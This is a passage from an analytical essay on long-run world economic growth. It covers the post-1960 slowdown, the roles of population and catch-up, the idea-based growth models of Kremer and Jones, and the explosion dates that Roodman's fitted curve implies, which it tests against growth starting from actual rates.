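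A reader of the essay objected that the graph's shape depends on choosing 2020 as the end point. If the end point is moved to 2050 or 2100, the latest points bunch together and a straight line passes through nearly all of them. This is a serious objection, because the graph's whole purpose is to show a break in 1960. Alexander replied that Christiano had plotted the same data against the size of the economy, which requires no end date, and found the same pattern. The slowdown also appears in plain averages, such as those in the table, which don't require an end date either. Alexander's parallel graph for income per person is much weaker, as he admits, because he left out the periods in which incomes fell.

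The population explanation fits the timing well, since world population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, when GWP growth also peaked. But slower population growth directly accounts for only 0.4 points of the 1.5-point fall in GWP growth. Alexander could answer that it also means fewer inventors, but a shortage of inventors would slow the frontier first, and the number of researchers in the leading economies kept rising steeply for decades after 1960. Population is therefore a better explanation for why growth stopped accelerating than for why it fell.

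Alexander also writes that the economy has settled into constant growth of 2% a year. That is the rate for income per person; GWP has grown by more than 3% a year. He does not think constant growth has to be permanent. If AI systems can do research, extra output could once again buy more researchers, and growth could accelerate again.

### Why population growth and catch-up run out

Population growth and catch-up supplied most of the acceleration, and neither can continue indefinitely. The medium version of the UN's 2024 projections has world population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. Growth averages less than 0.4% a year until the peak. Projections this long depend on guesses about how many children people not yet born will have. But even in the high version of the UN's 2019 projections, which Roodman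 cites, population growth falls to 0.7% a year by 2100, well under half the 1950–73 rate.

Catch-up growth can last only until the gap with the leader closes. The economist Robert Lucas gave a simple model of this in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000). In the model, all countries begin poor and stagnant. One starts to grow at a steady rate and becomes the leader, and the others start later, at different dates. A country that starts late can borrow technology from those ahead, so it grows faster the further behind it is. Its growth slows as the gap closes, until it matches the leader's.

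In such a model, world growth first rises and then falls. Early on, most countries are still stagnant, so the leader pulls away and the catch-up term is negative. The term becomes positive when many countries are growing fast at once, then shrinks towards zero once nearly all have started growing and most of the gaps have closed. The term's sign in Maddison's data follows the first part of that path, except for a reversal in 1973–89. World output can therefore accelerate temporarily without any acceleration at the frontier.

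How long the fast phase lasts depends on how quickly gaps close. One of the OECD models in Liu and McKibbin's survey assumes that countries close 2.4% of the logarithmic gap in labour efficiency (output per worker after allowing for capital) each year. If income followed the same rule, a country with a fifth of the leader's income would grow about 3.9 percentage points a year faster than the leader. After 29 years, half the logarithmic gap would remain, and the country would have about 45% of the leader's income and grow 1.9 points faster. After another 29 years, it would grow about one point faster.

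Catch-up has been much less orderly in practice. Liu and McKibbin report that income per person has risen nearly tenfold in upper-middle-income countries since 1960, compared with about fourfold in high-income countries. Low-income countries have stagnated. They cite a 2020 review by Johnson and Papageorgiou, which found a broad consensus that poor countries do not in general converge on rich ones, and that growth in most of them stops and starts. In their baseline, Liu and McKibbin allow only some developing Asian economies to catch up with the United States. This is evidence against Lucas's assumption that every country eventually joins in, but it does not help the case for continued acceleration, because countries that never catch up add nothing to the catch-up term.

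Even if every country reached the American level of income per person by 2100, GWP would grow more slowly than it did in the 1950s and 1960s, and far more slowly than 30% a year. In 2008 American income per person was 4.1 times the world average. Closing that gap by 2100 would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth over those 92 years and nothing afterwards. If American income per person also grew by 1.8% a year and population followed the UN's medium path, GWP would grow by about 3.8% a year on average.

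### World growth late in the century

Liu and McKibbin compare projections from international organisations, banks, government agencies and universities. Most use a production function in which output depends on capital, labour and technology, and all assume some convergence in technology between countries. For 2025–50, projected growth in world income per person ranges from 1.04% to 2.72% a year, with an average of 1.87%. For the United States, the range is 0.89% to 2.1% and the average is 1.46%. The difference between the two averages implies that catch-up adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to world growth, although some of the studies behind them differ. Adding population growth of about 0.6% a year, from the UN's medium projection, brings GWP growth to about 2.5%.

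Growth slows over the period in most of these projections. China has been the largest source of catch-up, and its income per person grew by 8.4% a year in 2000–2019. The studies project growth of 3.4% a year on average in 2025–50. They attribute the slowdown to an ageing population, a shift from investment to consumption and a narrower gap with richer countries.

If the UN's medium projection is right, population will have stopped growing by the last decades of the century. The table combines this projection with different assumptions about the frontier and catch-up. Its last row uses the high projection from 2019 instead.

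| Case for the late twenty-first century | Frontier | Catch-up | Population | GWP growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier at its old pace, catch-up over | 1.8 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Frontier at the average projected for 2025–50, catch-up over | 1.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Frontier at its old pace, catch-up continuing at the 2025–50 rate | 1.8 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Frontier at its old pace, catch-up over, high population | 1.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

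The most natural reading is growth of a little under 2% a year, about half the present rate, which would double output roughly every 40 years. The high-population case matches what Roodman, citing Lucas, gives as the conventional expectation, that growth will converge to 2.5% a year or less. Growth could also be lower than in any row of the table. The OECD model with the 2.4% convergence rate assumes that labour efficiency at the frontier eventually improves by only 1% a year, and ageing will reduce the number of workers per person in most countries.

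These figures assume no dramatic change in technology. Liu and McKibbin state that the projections they survey are conservative about major breakthroughs, and few of the studies discuss AI. Their averages are therefore a baseline for a world without transformative AI, not evidence that it won't arrive. They also ran a scenario in which AI raises American productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.0% a year by 2030 and holds it there until 2050. American income per person then grows by an average of 1.8% a year in 2025–50 instead of 1.4%, which only restores the rate of the past 150 years.

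## Can one theory explain both records?

One family of growth models can produce both a long acceleration in world output and steady growth at the frontier. These models formalize the loop that Scott Alexander described, in which more output supported more people, who found more ideas, which raised output again. The demographic transition ended this loop. The models explain the acceleration better than why frontier growth then stayed so close to 2%, and some economists doubt that growth accelerated steadily at all.

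### Ideas and increasing returns

Two factories can use the same design for a lathe at the same time, although they cannot use the same lathe. Economists call goods like the design nonrival, and Paul Romer made this property central to growth theory in a 1990 paper. Output in Roodman's toy economy rose fourfold when every input doubled because the second copy of each factory could use the same ideas as the first. An economy has increasing returns to scale when doubling all the inputs more than doubles output.

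Land weakens this effect, because nobody can build a second copy of it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, a study of world population over a million years, wrote output as

Y = A × P^α × T^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, P is population and T is land, which Kremer sets to 1 because it never changes. The exponent α shows how strongly output responds to extra people. Kremer takes it to be about two-thirds, so that landowners would receive a third of output as rent. Doubling the population then raises output by 59% and lowers income per person by about a fifth. Doubling population and technology together multiplies output by 3.2, so returns are still increasing.

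### The idea equation

The theory also needs to explain where technology comes from. Charles Jones, whose tests of the American record rejected two popular families of models, proposed this equation in the 1990s:

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

- R is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures how productive they are.
- λ shows what happens when more people do research at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
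- φ shows how existing technology affects research. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If it is below zero, researchers have already found the easy ideas and the rest are harder.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, more researchers raise the growth rate, while a higher level of technology lowers it. The research equation that Jones rejected, in which growth is proportional to the number of researchers, is the special case where λ and φ both equal 1.

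Kremer argues that φ cannot be above 1, because growth would then speed up at an increasing rate even with a constant number of researchers. Growth of income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century, but it certainly did not rise by as much again in the twentieth. Recent evidence points to a much lower value. Roodman notes that a study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that ideas are getting harder to find, implies a φ of about −2.1 for the United States in 1930–2015.

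The growth rate now depends on how the number of researchers, R, changes. If a constant share of people do research, R is proportional to population.

### When output feeds population

Kremer's model starts from the view of Thomas Malthus that technology limits population. The derivation has four steps.

1. Income per person is output divided by population, which is A / P^(1−α).
2. Population grows when income is above some level and shrinks when income is below it. Income therefore keeps returning to that level.
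3. For income to stay the same, P^(1−α) has to grow as fast as A. Population growth therefore equals the growth of technology divided by (1−α). With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.
4. In the simplest version of the idea equation, with λ and φ equal to 1, technology grows at δ × P. Population therefore grows at δ × P / (1−α).

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the super-exponential pattern in the world record. Because income per person is constant, total output follows the same path.

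With other values of λ and φ, the growth rate is proportional to a power of the population:

growth rate = s × P^B, where B = λ − (1−α)(1−φ)

Here s is a constant, and B is the scale exponent, which measures how strongly growth rises with population. When B is 1, doubling the population doubles the growth rate. When B is zero, growth is steady, and when B is negative, growth slows as the population gets larger. Increasing returns therefore produce an acceleration only if ideas also come fast enough to outweigh the shortage of land.

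Kremer tested the prediction on 37 estimates of world population and its growth, beginning a million years ago. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. For 1900, when 1.6 billion people were alive, the line gives annual growth of 0.85%, compared with actual growth of 0.83%. For 1980, when 4.5 billion were alive, it gives 2.3%, compared with 1.8%. Kremer's estimates of B range from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the data and whether the data ended in 1960 or 1980. He warns against relying on these estimates too heavily.

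As long as technology spreads between countries, even slowly, only their total population matters in the model, so it does not imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use ideas from the whole world.

### Five regions without contact

A world population series cannot show whether larger populations caused technology to advance or something else drove both. Kremer therefore looked for regions that ideas could not spread between. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small nearby Flinders Island. If these regions began with similar technology and with populations proportional to their land area, the largest should have advanced fastest.

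By 1500 the regions ranked in exactly that order. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked some mainland tools, such as the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of this ranking would be 1 in 120, because there are 120 ways to order five regions.

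| Region | Land, million km² | Population around 1500, millions | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85, by construction |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | – |

The ranking is good evidence that size matters, but five regions are few, and large regions have other advantages. Davidson points out that more of Eurasia's wild plants and animals were apparently suitable for farming than Australia's, which alone might explain why Australians did not develop it. Larger areas are also likely to contain more species, so land area may have helped technology directly. The 1 in 120 calculation compares Kremer's model only with chance, not with explanations of this kind.

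The last column shows a more demanding test. Kremer set the model's one constant to match the Old World's population density, then calculated densities for the other regions. The model correctly gives Australia and Tasmania densities that barely rose above their starting level. For the Americas, however, it gives less than a sixth of Kremer's estimate, which is itself at the low end of the range historians have proposed. Matching the Old World also requires a constant about six times the value implied by world population data.

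The calculation is also very sensitive to the constant. A constant 1% lower would give the Old World about 160 million people in 1500 instead of 407 million, and one 1% higher would make the population infinite before 1500. Kremer acknowledges that the data are poor and that the model is sensitive to its starting point. The order of the regions therefore supports his theory better than the densities do.

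### When population grows at its own rate

Now suppose that population grows by n a year whatever happens to output. The number of researchers then also grows at n, so the numerator of the idea equation, δ × R^λ, grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate g, the denominator grows at (1−φ)g. The growth rate of technology can be constant only if these two are equal, which gives

g = λn / (1−φ)

In a modern economy, where land matters little, income per person also grows at about this rate, provided A is measured so that a 1% rise in it raises income by 1%. If land's share of output were still a third, income growth would be lower by a third of n. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model.

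If λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and population grows by 1% a year, technology grows at 1 × 1% / 0.5, or 2% a year. Over 70 years the number of researchers doubles and the level of technology quadruples. The growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers divided by the square root of the technology level. The number of researchers and that square root have both doubled, so growth is still 2%. If population grew by only 0.4% a year, technology growth would settle at 0.8%. If population stopped growing, technology would still improve, but at a rate that declined towards zero.

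In the same example, a country that does more research grows faster only temporarily, but the boost can last for generations. Suppose the share of people in research doubles once and then stays there. Growth jumps from 2% to 4%, then falls as the higher level of technology makes further progress harder. It takes about 40 years to fall to 3% and eventually returns to 2%. Income ends up four times as high as it would otherwise have been.

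Both cases use the same idea equation, so the same λ and φ should fit the ancient world and the modern frontier. Kremer, who credits the idea to Robert Lucas, solved for the values that fit both. He required B to equal 1 in the past, and technology to grow by 2% a year in the present with population growth of 1%, which gives λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4. A λ above 1 means that researchers become more productive as their number rises, perhaps because they can specialise and exchange ideas.

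| Values used | λ | φ | B, if land takes a third of output | Growth of technology if population grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| Based on recent American research | 1 | −2.1 | about 0 | 0.3% |

The first two rows give an accelerating past and a plausible present, so one theory can cover both records. The last row fits neither. Ideas would be so hard to find that growth would never have accelerated, and population growth of 1% would now support very little income growth. The result for the past depends on land's share of output, however. Kremer also considers a version in which people accumulate capital and land takes only a tenth of output, and there B is about 0.7 even with a φ of −2.1. The low long-run growth rate in the last column does not depend on land's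 share, so it is harder to explain away.

### The demographic transition as the switch

The theory also has to explain why the economy moves from one case to the other. In Kremer's fuller model, accelerating growth causes the move. Population takes time to respond to better technology, and there is a limit to how fast it can grow. If land takes a third of output, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per person from rising. When technology improved by 0.1% a year, population growth of 0.3% was enough. World population growth peaked at about 2%, which could offset technological growth of at most about 0.7% a year. Once technology improved faster than that, income per person had to rise.

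Kremer then assumes that population growth rises with income among poor people and falls with it among richer ones. Several theories support this assumption. For example, when wages are higher, parents give up more income for each hour they spend on children. As incomes rise, population growth peaks and then declines, so the model produces the demographic transition by itself.

Jones (working paper 1999, published 2001) derives the same pattern from the choices of individual families. When wages rise, subsistence takes up a smaller share of income, so poor families can afford more children. Higher wages also raise the income a parent gives up by spending time on children instead of work, and this effect dominates at high incomes. In the fitted model, population growth is about zero at a yearly income of $250 in 1990 prices, 1.8% at $2,800 to $4,500, and 0.8% at $20,000. Some of the figures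 behind this curve, including those for the lowest and highest incomes, are Jones's rough guesses.

Oded Galor and David Weil proposed a different cause in a 2000 paper. As Davidson explains their model, fertility falls when technology improves quickly, not when people become rich. Roodman describes Galor's argument that faster progress raises the demand for skills, so parents have fewer children and educate each of them more. Their model and Jones's both produce the long acceleration, but they predict different growth afterward. Jones's comes to resemble a semi-endogenous model, in which slower population growth means slower income growth, while Galor and Weil's comes to resemble Romer's 1990 model, in which growth can stay constant.

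The dates fit reasonably well. Fertility began to fall in the leading countries around 1880, close to the time when frontier growth became steady. Worldwide, it fell much later. According to Roodman, women averaged about 5.0 children in 1950–55 and 2.5 in 2015–20, and world output stopped accelerating in the 1960s. Davidson regards the demographic transition as the natural explanation for why curves fitted to the distant past overpredict twentieth-century growth.

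Jones also simulated his model from 25,000 BCE onwards. Without outside shocks, it produces thousands of years of almost no income growth, then a sharp rise around the Industrial Revolution, but it overestimates population throughout. To match population exactly, he let the share of output paid to inventors vary over time, which he interprets as changes in the strength of property rights. In this version, people found about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as at the start. That increase is the product of a factor of 108 from a larger population, 4 from researchers building on earlier ideas, and 245 from better rewards for inventors.

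The last factor is the largest and the least certain. Jones calculated how strong property rights would have to be for the model to fit, rather than measuring them, and he notes that he has about as many parameters as data points. The factor of 245 could therefore stand for anything that made people better at finding ideas, including science and schooling. When Jones kept the rewards at their nineteenth-century level, the Industrial Revolution came more than 300 years later in the model. So even in a theory of accelerating growth, the timing depends on institutions that the theory does not explain.

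The simulation does not reproduce steady frontier growth either. Growth in income per person averages 1.6% a year in the twentieth century and 2.1% in the twenty-first, peaks around 2125, and then declines. Population growth peaks in 2025 instead of the 1960s, and world population reaches about 25 billion. Because the model describes the whole world, not the United States, its varying income growth is not a direct failure, but it shows that a demographic transition alone does not produce a constant growth rate.

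### Why a constant rate is hard to explain

Suppose the number of researchers never changes and technology starts out growing by 2% a year. If φ is exactly 1, growth stays at 2% forever. If φ is 0.9, growth falls to about 1.5% after 150 years and keeps falling. If φ is 1.1, growth reaches about 2.9% after 150 years and becomes infinite after 500. Growth therefore stays constant only if φ is exactly 1, and nothing in the theory explains why it would be. If the number of researchers rises steadily, growth accelerates even when φ is exactly 1.

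Many other growth models have the same problem. Davidson describes a 2007 proof by Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models can produce constant growth only if some parameter has one exact value. Roodman reaches a similar conclusion for models in which every input depends on output, writing that steady growth appears in such a model only when "assumed into it". Many standard forecasts avoid the problem by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate, which reproduces the American record without explaining it.

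The difficulty should not count too heavily against a forecast of steady growth for the next few decades. If a parameter is slightly off the exact value that steady growth requires, the growth rate drifts slowly, and 150 years of noisy data might not reveal a small drift. The drift matters much more over several centuries.

Jones explains constant growth in income by constant growth in population. Income grows at the rate λn/(1−φ), where n is the population growth rate, so for any φ below 1 growth is steady as long as n is. A steady n is at least natural in biology, since each generation produces the next in proportion to its own size. Davidson thinks population growth is about 75% likely to be the ultimate explanation for the recent steady period.

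One objection is that American population growth fell by about three-quarters over two centuries while income growth stayed steady. Jones can reply that ideas come from all the countries near the frontier, so the population of one country is the wrong measure. But population growth is slowing almost everywhere, so the theory that best explains steady growth in the past implies slower growth in the future.

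Pietro Peretto's 2020 paper *Robust Endogenous Growth*, which Davidson summarises, proposes a different answer. In its model, more research spending alone would make growth accelerate, but new firms enter the market and divide the spending, so each firm does no more research than before. Market incentives bring in new firms at exactly the rate that keeps growth constant, and no parameter needs an exact value.

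Davidson objects that Peretto's model implies the number of firms grows faster than the population, whereas in many industries a few firms have been taking a larger share of the market. He also objects that, in the model, output would reach infinity in finite time if a government banned new firms. The entry of new firms would then be an enormous market failure, which is hard to believe. The model still made Davidson think steady growth slightly more likely, because it shows that some balancing force might exist even if Peretto has not found the right one. Galor and Weil's model contains another possible balancing force, since faster growth lowers fertility, which slows growth again.

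### A balance of passing trends

A simpler possibility is that several temporary trends have happened to add up to 2% growth, and nothing keeps it there. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, distinguishes a balanced growth path, which an economy could follow forever, from a constant growth path, on which growth is equally steady but depends on something that must eventually stop. For example, if a country raised the share of output it invests a little every year, income could grow at a constant rate above its long-run rate. But the share could never exceed 100%, and growth would decline once the share stopped rising.

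Jones thinks American education and research have followed this second pattern. In 1940 fewer than 25% of American adults had finished high school, and about 5% had four or more years of college. By 1993 the figures were above 80% and 20%. The share of workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993. Each increase gives growth a boost that fades slowly, as in the example where the research share doubled, so a series of increases can look like a stable growth rate.

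To measure these effects, Jones wrote output per worker as the product of four terms: capital relative to output, the share of workers who make goods instead of doing research, the skill of each worker, and the stock of ideas. Capital relative to output has had no trend. That leaves skills, which grow with education, and ideas, which grow with the number of researchers in the world. That number grows when population grows or a larger share of people do research.

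More than 80% of American growth between 1950 and 1993 came from temporary trends in education and research, and less than 20% came from world population growth. The working-paper version, Jones (2000), attributes 30% of growth to education, 50% to the rising share of people in research and 10–15% to population. Output grew by about 2% a year over the period, so population growth alone would have supported growth of 0.2% or 0.3% a year.

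*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) repeated the exercise for growth since 1950 and attributed more than three-quarters of it to rising education and research. The figures in the draft run to 2007 and differ a little from the earlier ones, mainly because they use an official index of labour quality instead of years of schooling. A 2022 article by Jones, whose abstract appears on his website in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, adds a third passing trend, a decline in the misallocation of resources, and concludes that growth at the frontier could slow markedly.

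These shares depend on the idea equation, which Jones assumed without testing it separately. They also begin in 1950, while the steady record begins around 1870. Jones thinks education and research were probably rising before 1950 too, but the accounting does not show that they rose at the right speed to keep growth near 1.8% through the whole period. An economist who finds it suspicious that φ should equal exactly 1 may be just as suspicious of several unrelated trends adding up to the same growth rate for 150 years.

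The trends will not necessarily end soon. Gains in education have already slowed, but only a little over 0.75% of American workers did research in 1993, and if that share kept tripling every 43 years, it would not reach 10% until the 2090s. Fernald and Jones add that China, India and other emerging economies may allow a few more decades of rapid growth in the number of researchers. The accounting is therefore strong evidence that maintaining 2% growth takes continued effort, but weaker evidence about when that growth will end.

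### One change instead of a long acceleration

Not everyone accepts that growth accelerated steadily before it levelled off. According to Davidson, most papers on growth over the very long run emphasise a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. In Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 model, technology improves at a rate the model takes as given. At first, production needs a lot of land, so each additional worker adds less output than the last. Once technology is good enough, firms can profitably use methods that need much less land. Land then stops holding back income, and growth in income per person rises to its modern rate and stays there.

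On this account, growth was slow before the change and steady after it, so a smooth curve fitted to the whole world record combines two different economies. Flat incomes before 1800 are consistent with both this account and steady acceleration, because in both, population growth absorbs the gains from technology. Early population figures are more informative, since steady acceleration should appear in them long before there were factories.

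Population estimates from before industrialization partly support Kremer. World population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600, so growth rose at least twice before industrialization. However, the first increase coincides with the spread of farming and could be another one-time change. Growth also stopped rising for long periods. By Kremer's own figures, population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE, more than twice as fast as over the following 1,700 years. He attributes such slow periods to wars and plagues. The figures before 200 BCE are based on archaeology instead of censuses.

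Formal tests do not settle the matter. Kremer found no break in 1800 in the full series, but he did find one when he ended the series in 1960. He thinks research may have become more productive at that time. Davidson reports that Roodman's model of smoothly accelerating growth predicts too little growth around the Industrial Revolution. He also notes that the rise in world growth between 1500 and 1900 is consistent with one slow change, a view that the researcher Ben Garfinkel has defended.

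The Hansen and Prescott model also has a weakness: technology advances at a given rate regardless of population. The order of Kremer's five regions would then be a coincidence, or the result of differences in plants, animals and land. Davidson concludes that increasing returns were probably important over the very long run and that structural changes around the Industrial Revolution also mattered. This fits Jones's simulation, where both are necessary.

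If the single-change account is right, we can't use the curve through the world record to date the next acceleration, though there could still be one. Davidson argues that anyone who rules out another jump has to explain why such changes happened in the past but cannot happen again. But farming and industry are only two examples, thousands of years apart, so they are very weak evidence of when a third might come.

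## What dates does the world record imply?

A curve fitted to the whole world record reaches infinite output around the middle of this century, and Roodman's preferred date is 2047. That date assumes an economy that now grows by about 7% a year. If the curve starts instead from the world economy's actual growth rate of 3% or so, it reaches infinity in the 2070s or 2080s. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reads the same history as a few long stretches of steady growth with jumps between them. His method puts the next jump anywhere from the 2030s to the 2160s.

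### Growth that depends on size

When von Foerster made his 1960 forecast, he drew a curve through population figures plotted against the calendar. Roodman models the process instead. He writes down how fast output grows at any moment, given its size, and the dates follow from that. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is GWP in billions of dollars at 1990 prices. Kremer's version made growth depend on the number of people, while this one makes it depend on output.

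- The term s × Y^B stands for output that people reinvest in whatever makes them productive. B is the scale exponent. If it is 0.55, doubling output raises the growth rate by 46%, and a tenfold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by about 3.5.
- δ is a constant that does not depend on size. It is negative in Roodman's fits, so it acts as depreciation: tools wear out and people forget skills.
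- The random shock stands for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. It strikes at every instant, and its typical size grows with Y^(B/2). Roodman chose that form because it lets him solve the equation exactly, and he concedes that it may misstate how random history has been.

Depreciation matters only when the economy is tiny. In the preferred fit, it removes about 0.003% of output a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Roodman says a rate this low is implausible for machines or skills but could make sense if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run.

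He estimates the constants in four steps.

1. Take two neighbouring observations, such as $397 billion in 1700 and $741 billion in 1820.
2. Choose trial values for s, B, δ and the size of the shocks, and calculate the probability of every possible output in 1820 for an economy that stood at $397 billion in 1700.
3. Read off how probable the actual $741 billion was.
4. Do the same for every other pair, and look for the trial values that make the whole series most probable. The oldest observations count about a third as much as the newest, because they are the least certain.

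This procedure works with observations that are sometimes 5,000 years apart and sometimes ten. It also accounts for the lasting effects of shocks, such as a plague that shrinks the economy and so slows its later growth. Kremer's method, least squares, does not account for these effects. To compare the two, Roodman simulated histories with a true B of 0.552. His estimates scattered around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05, while those from least squares had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were slightly too high on average.

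The simulated histories explode at widely different times. Of the twenty that Roodman plots, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. For an economy that starts in 10,000 BCE, the median explosion date is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. The model gives a usable date only because it can be restarted from the known output of 2019.

### Four samples, four dates

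Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. They begin either a million years ago or in 10,000 BCE, and after 1950 they use either every year or only every tenth year plus 2019.

| Data | Observations | B | Median explosion date | Standard error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 100 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 38 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
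| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 97 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 35 | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |

He mildly prefers the last row, partly because starting in 10,000 BCE avoids fitting one equation to people before and after the evolution of language. The other reason is that, in the million-year fit that includes all the yearly data, an economy of $50 million, his figure for a million years ago, has a 98% chance of never taking off, so either our ancestors were very lucky or the model is wrong for that era.

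The reason for dropping the yearly data is less decisive. Output tends to fall back after a boom and recover after a slump, and Roodman argues that these short cycles bias B downwards. That is a fair point, but dropping the data moves the date from 2073 to 2047. The yearly sample also gives more weight to the best-measured decades, when growth did not accelerate. Its fitted equation implies growth of about 4.4% in an economy of 2019's size, much closer to the actual rate than the preferred fit's 7.1%.

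Neither version passes every statistical check. If the model were right, actual outputs would fall evenly across the range of outcomes it predicts, and one prediction error would not help predict the next. The yearly fits fail both tests. The ten-yearly fits fail the second, and Roodman says they may pass the first only because they have few observations.

Errors in the ancient figures matter less than the choice of sample. Scaling the estimates down by their margin of uncertainty, which is largest for the oldest figures, moves the preferred date only to 2050, and scaling them up moves it only to 2043. Using the economist Brad De Long's GWP estimates instead makes the preferred date nine years earlier.

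A formal test also overwhelmingly rejects constant exponential growth, but almost nobody believes that the world economy grew at one rate for 12,000 years. The test does not address the serious alternatives, which are a single change in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution and a short series of changes.

In the preferred fit, the chance that the economy never explodes is less than 1 in 10^69. Both that probability and the standard error of 8 years are calculated assuming the equation is correct.

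### From a growth rate to a date

The explosion date follows from two numbers, the scale exponent and the current growth rate. Leave out depreciation and shocks, and call the growth rate g. When output rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by B%. Output rises by g in a year, so the growth rate rises by the fraction B × g. It follows that 1/g falls by B every year. Output is infinite when 1/g reaches zero, so

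years until explosion = 1 / (B × g)

Roodman's preferred estimates are s = 0.000147 and B = 0.552. Output in 2019 was $73,640 billion, and 73,640^0.552 is about 486, so the curve implies growth of 7.1%. If g is 7%, 1/g is 14.3. It falls by 0.55 a year, so it reaches zero after 26 years. If g is 3%, 1/g is 33.3 and takes 61 years to reach zero at the same rate.

| Growth rate at the start | Years until growth passes 30% | Years until explosion | Explosion date, counting from 2019 |
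|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, from Roodman's curve | 20 | 26 | 2045 |
| 3.5%, the average for 2010–19 in his data | 46 | 52 | 2071 |
| 3% | 55 | 61 | 2080 |
| 2%, near the late-century rate without transformative AI | 85 | 91 | 2110 |

The date in the first row is two years earlier than Roodman's 2047, mainly because the calculation leaves out random shocks. A shock that cuts output by 10% adds about 6% to the time remaining, while one that raises output by 10% shortens it by only about 5%, so shocks delay the typical path a little.

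In every row, growth passes 30% about six years before the explosion. Davidson's reading of Roodman's model gives a median of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30%, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. The formula gives about 2041.

The width of Davidson's range depends on the shocks, and the fitted shocks don't resemble real ones. Roodman's estimates imply that, in an economy of 2019's size, growth in a single year would typically differ from its expected value by about 10 percentage points. In his own yearly data, world growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019. Real departures from the curve have been much smaller from year to year, but they have lasted for decades. A model with independent shocks can produce such a long departure only if each shock is very large.

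### Where the curve misses

In the model, the growth rate depends only on output, so an economy of $73,640 billion must grow by 7.1% regardless of how fast it has been growing. The next table compares actual growth over each period with the rate that the preferred fit gives for the economy's size at the start of the period, both calculated from Roodman's estimates and data.

| Period | Growth from the fitted curve, % a year | Actual growth, % a year |
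|---|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1950–60 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 1970–80 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1980–90 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 2010–19 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

Growth was above the model's curve for more than a century and has been below it since about 1980, by a widening margin. The model's figures in the table benefit from hindsight, because Roodman fitted it to data through 2019.

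Roodman also ran a stricter check. For each date he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated thousands of paths from the previous observation, and noted where actual output fell among them. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, so only one simulated path in twenty grew as much. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier fast growth. If the model were correct, three given dates in a row would all be above the 90th percentile about once in a thousand times. In recent decades, growth has instead been slower than the model predicted. His plain-language post points to four low values since 1990, and the paper describes all the observations since 1960 as low.

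The two errors affect a forecast differently. Fast growth in the nineteenth century suggests that growth can jump in ways a smooth curve misses, and a future jump would make the date earlier. Slow growth since 1960 directly affects the 2047 date, because the curve's present growth rate is about twice the real one.

### Starting from actual growth

Davidson's "growth multiplier" model is meant to correct for this. It starts from the recent growth rate and raises it as output grows, using multipliers taken from the historical record. This delays explosive growth by about 40 years, to the early 2080s.

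A simplified version with a fixed B shows where the delay comes from. If B is 0.55, the growth rate is multiplied by 1.46 every time output doubles.

| Doublings of output | Growth rate reached, % a year | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 19 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 32 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 41 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 47 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 52 |
| 6 | 29.5 | 54 |

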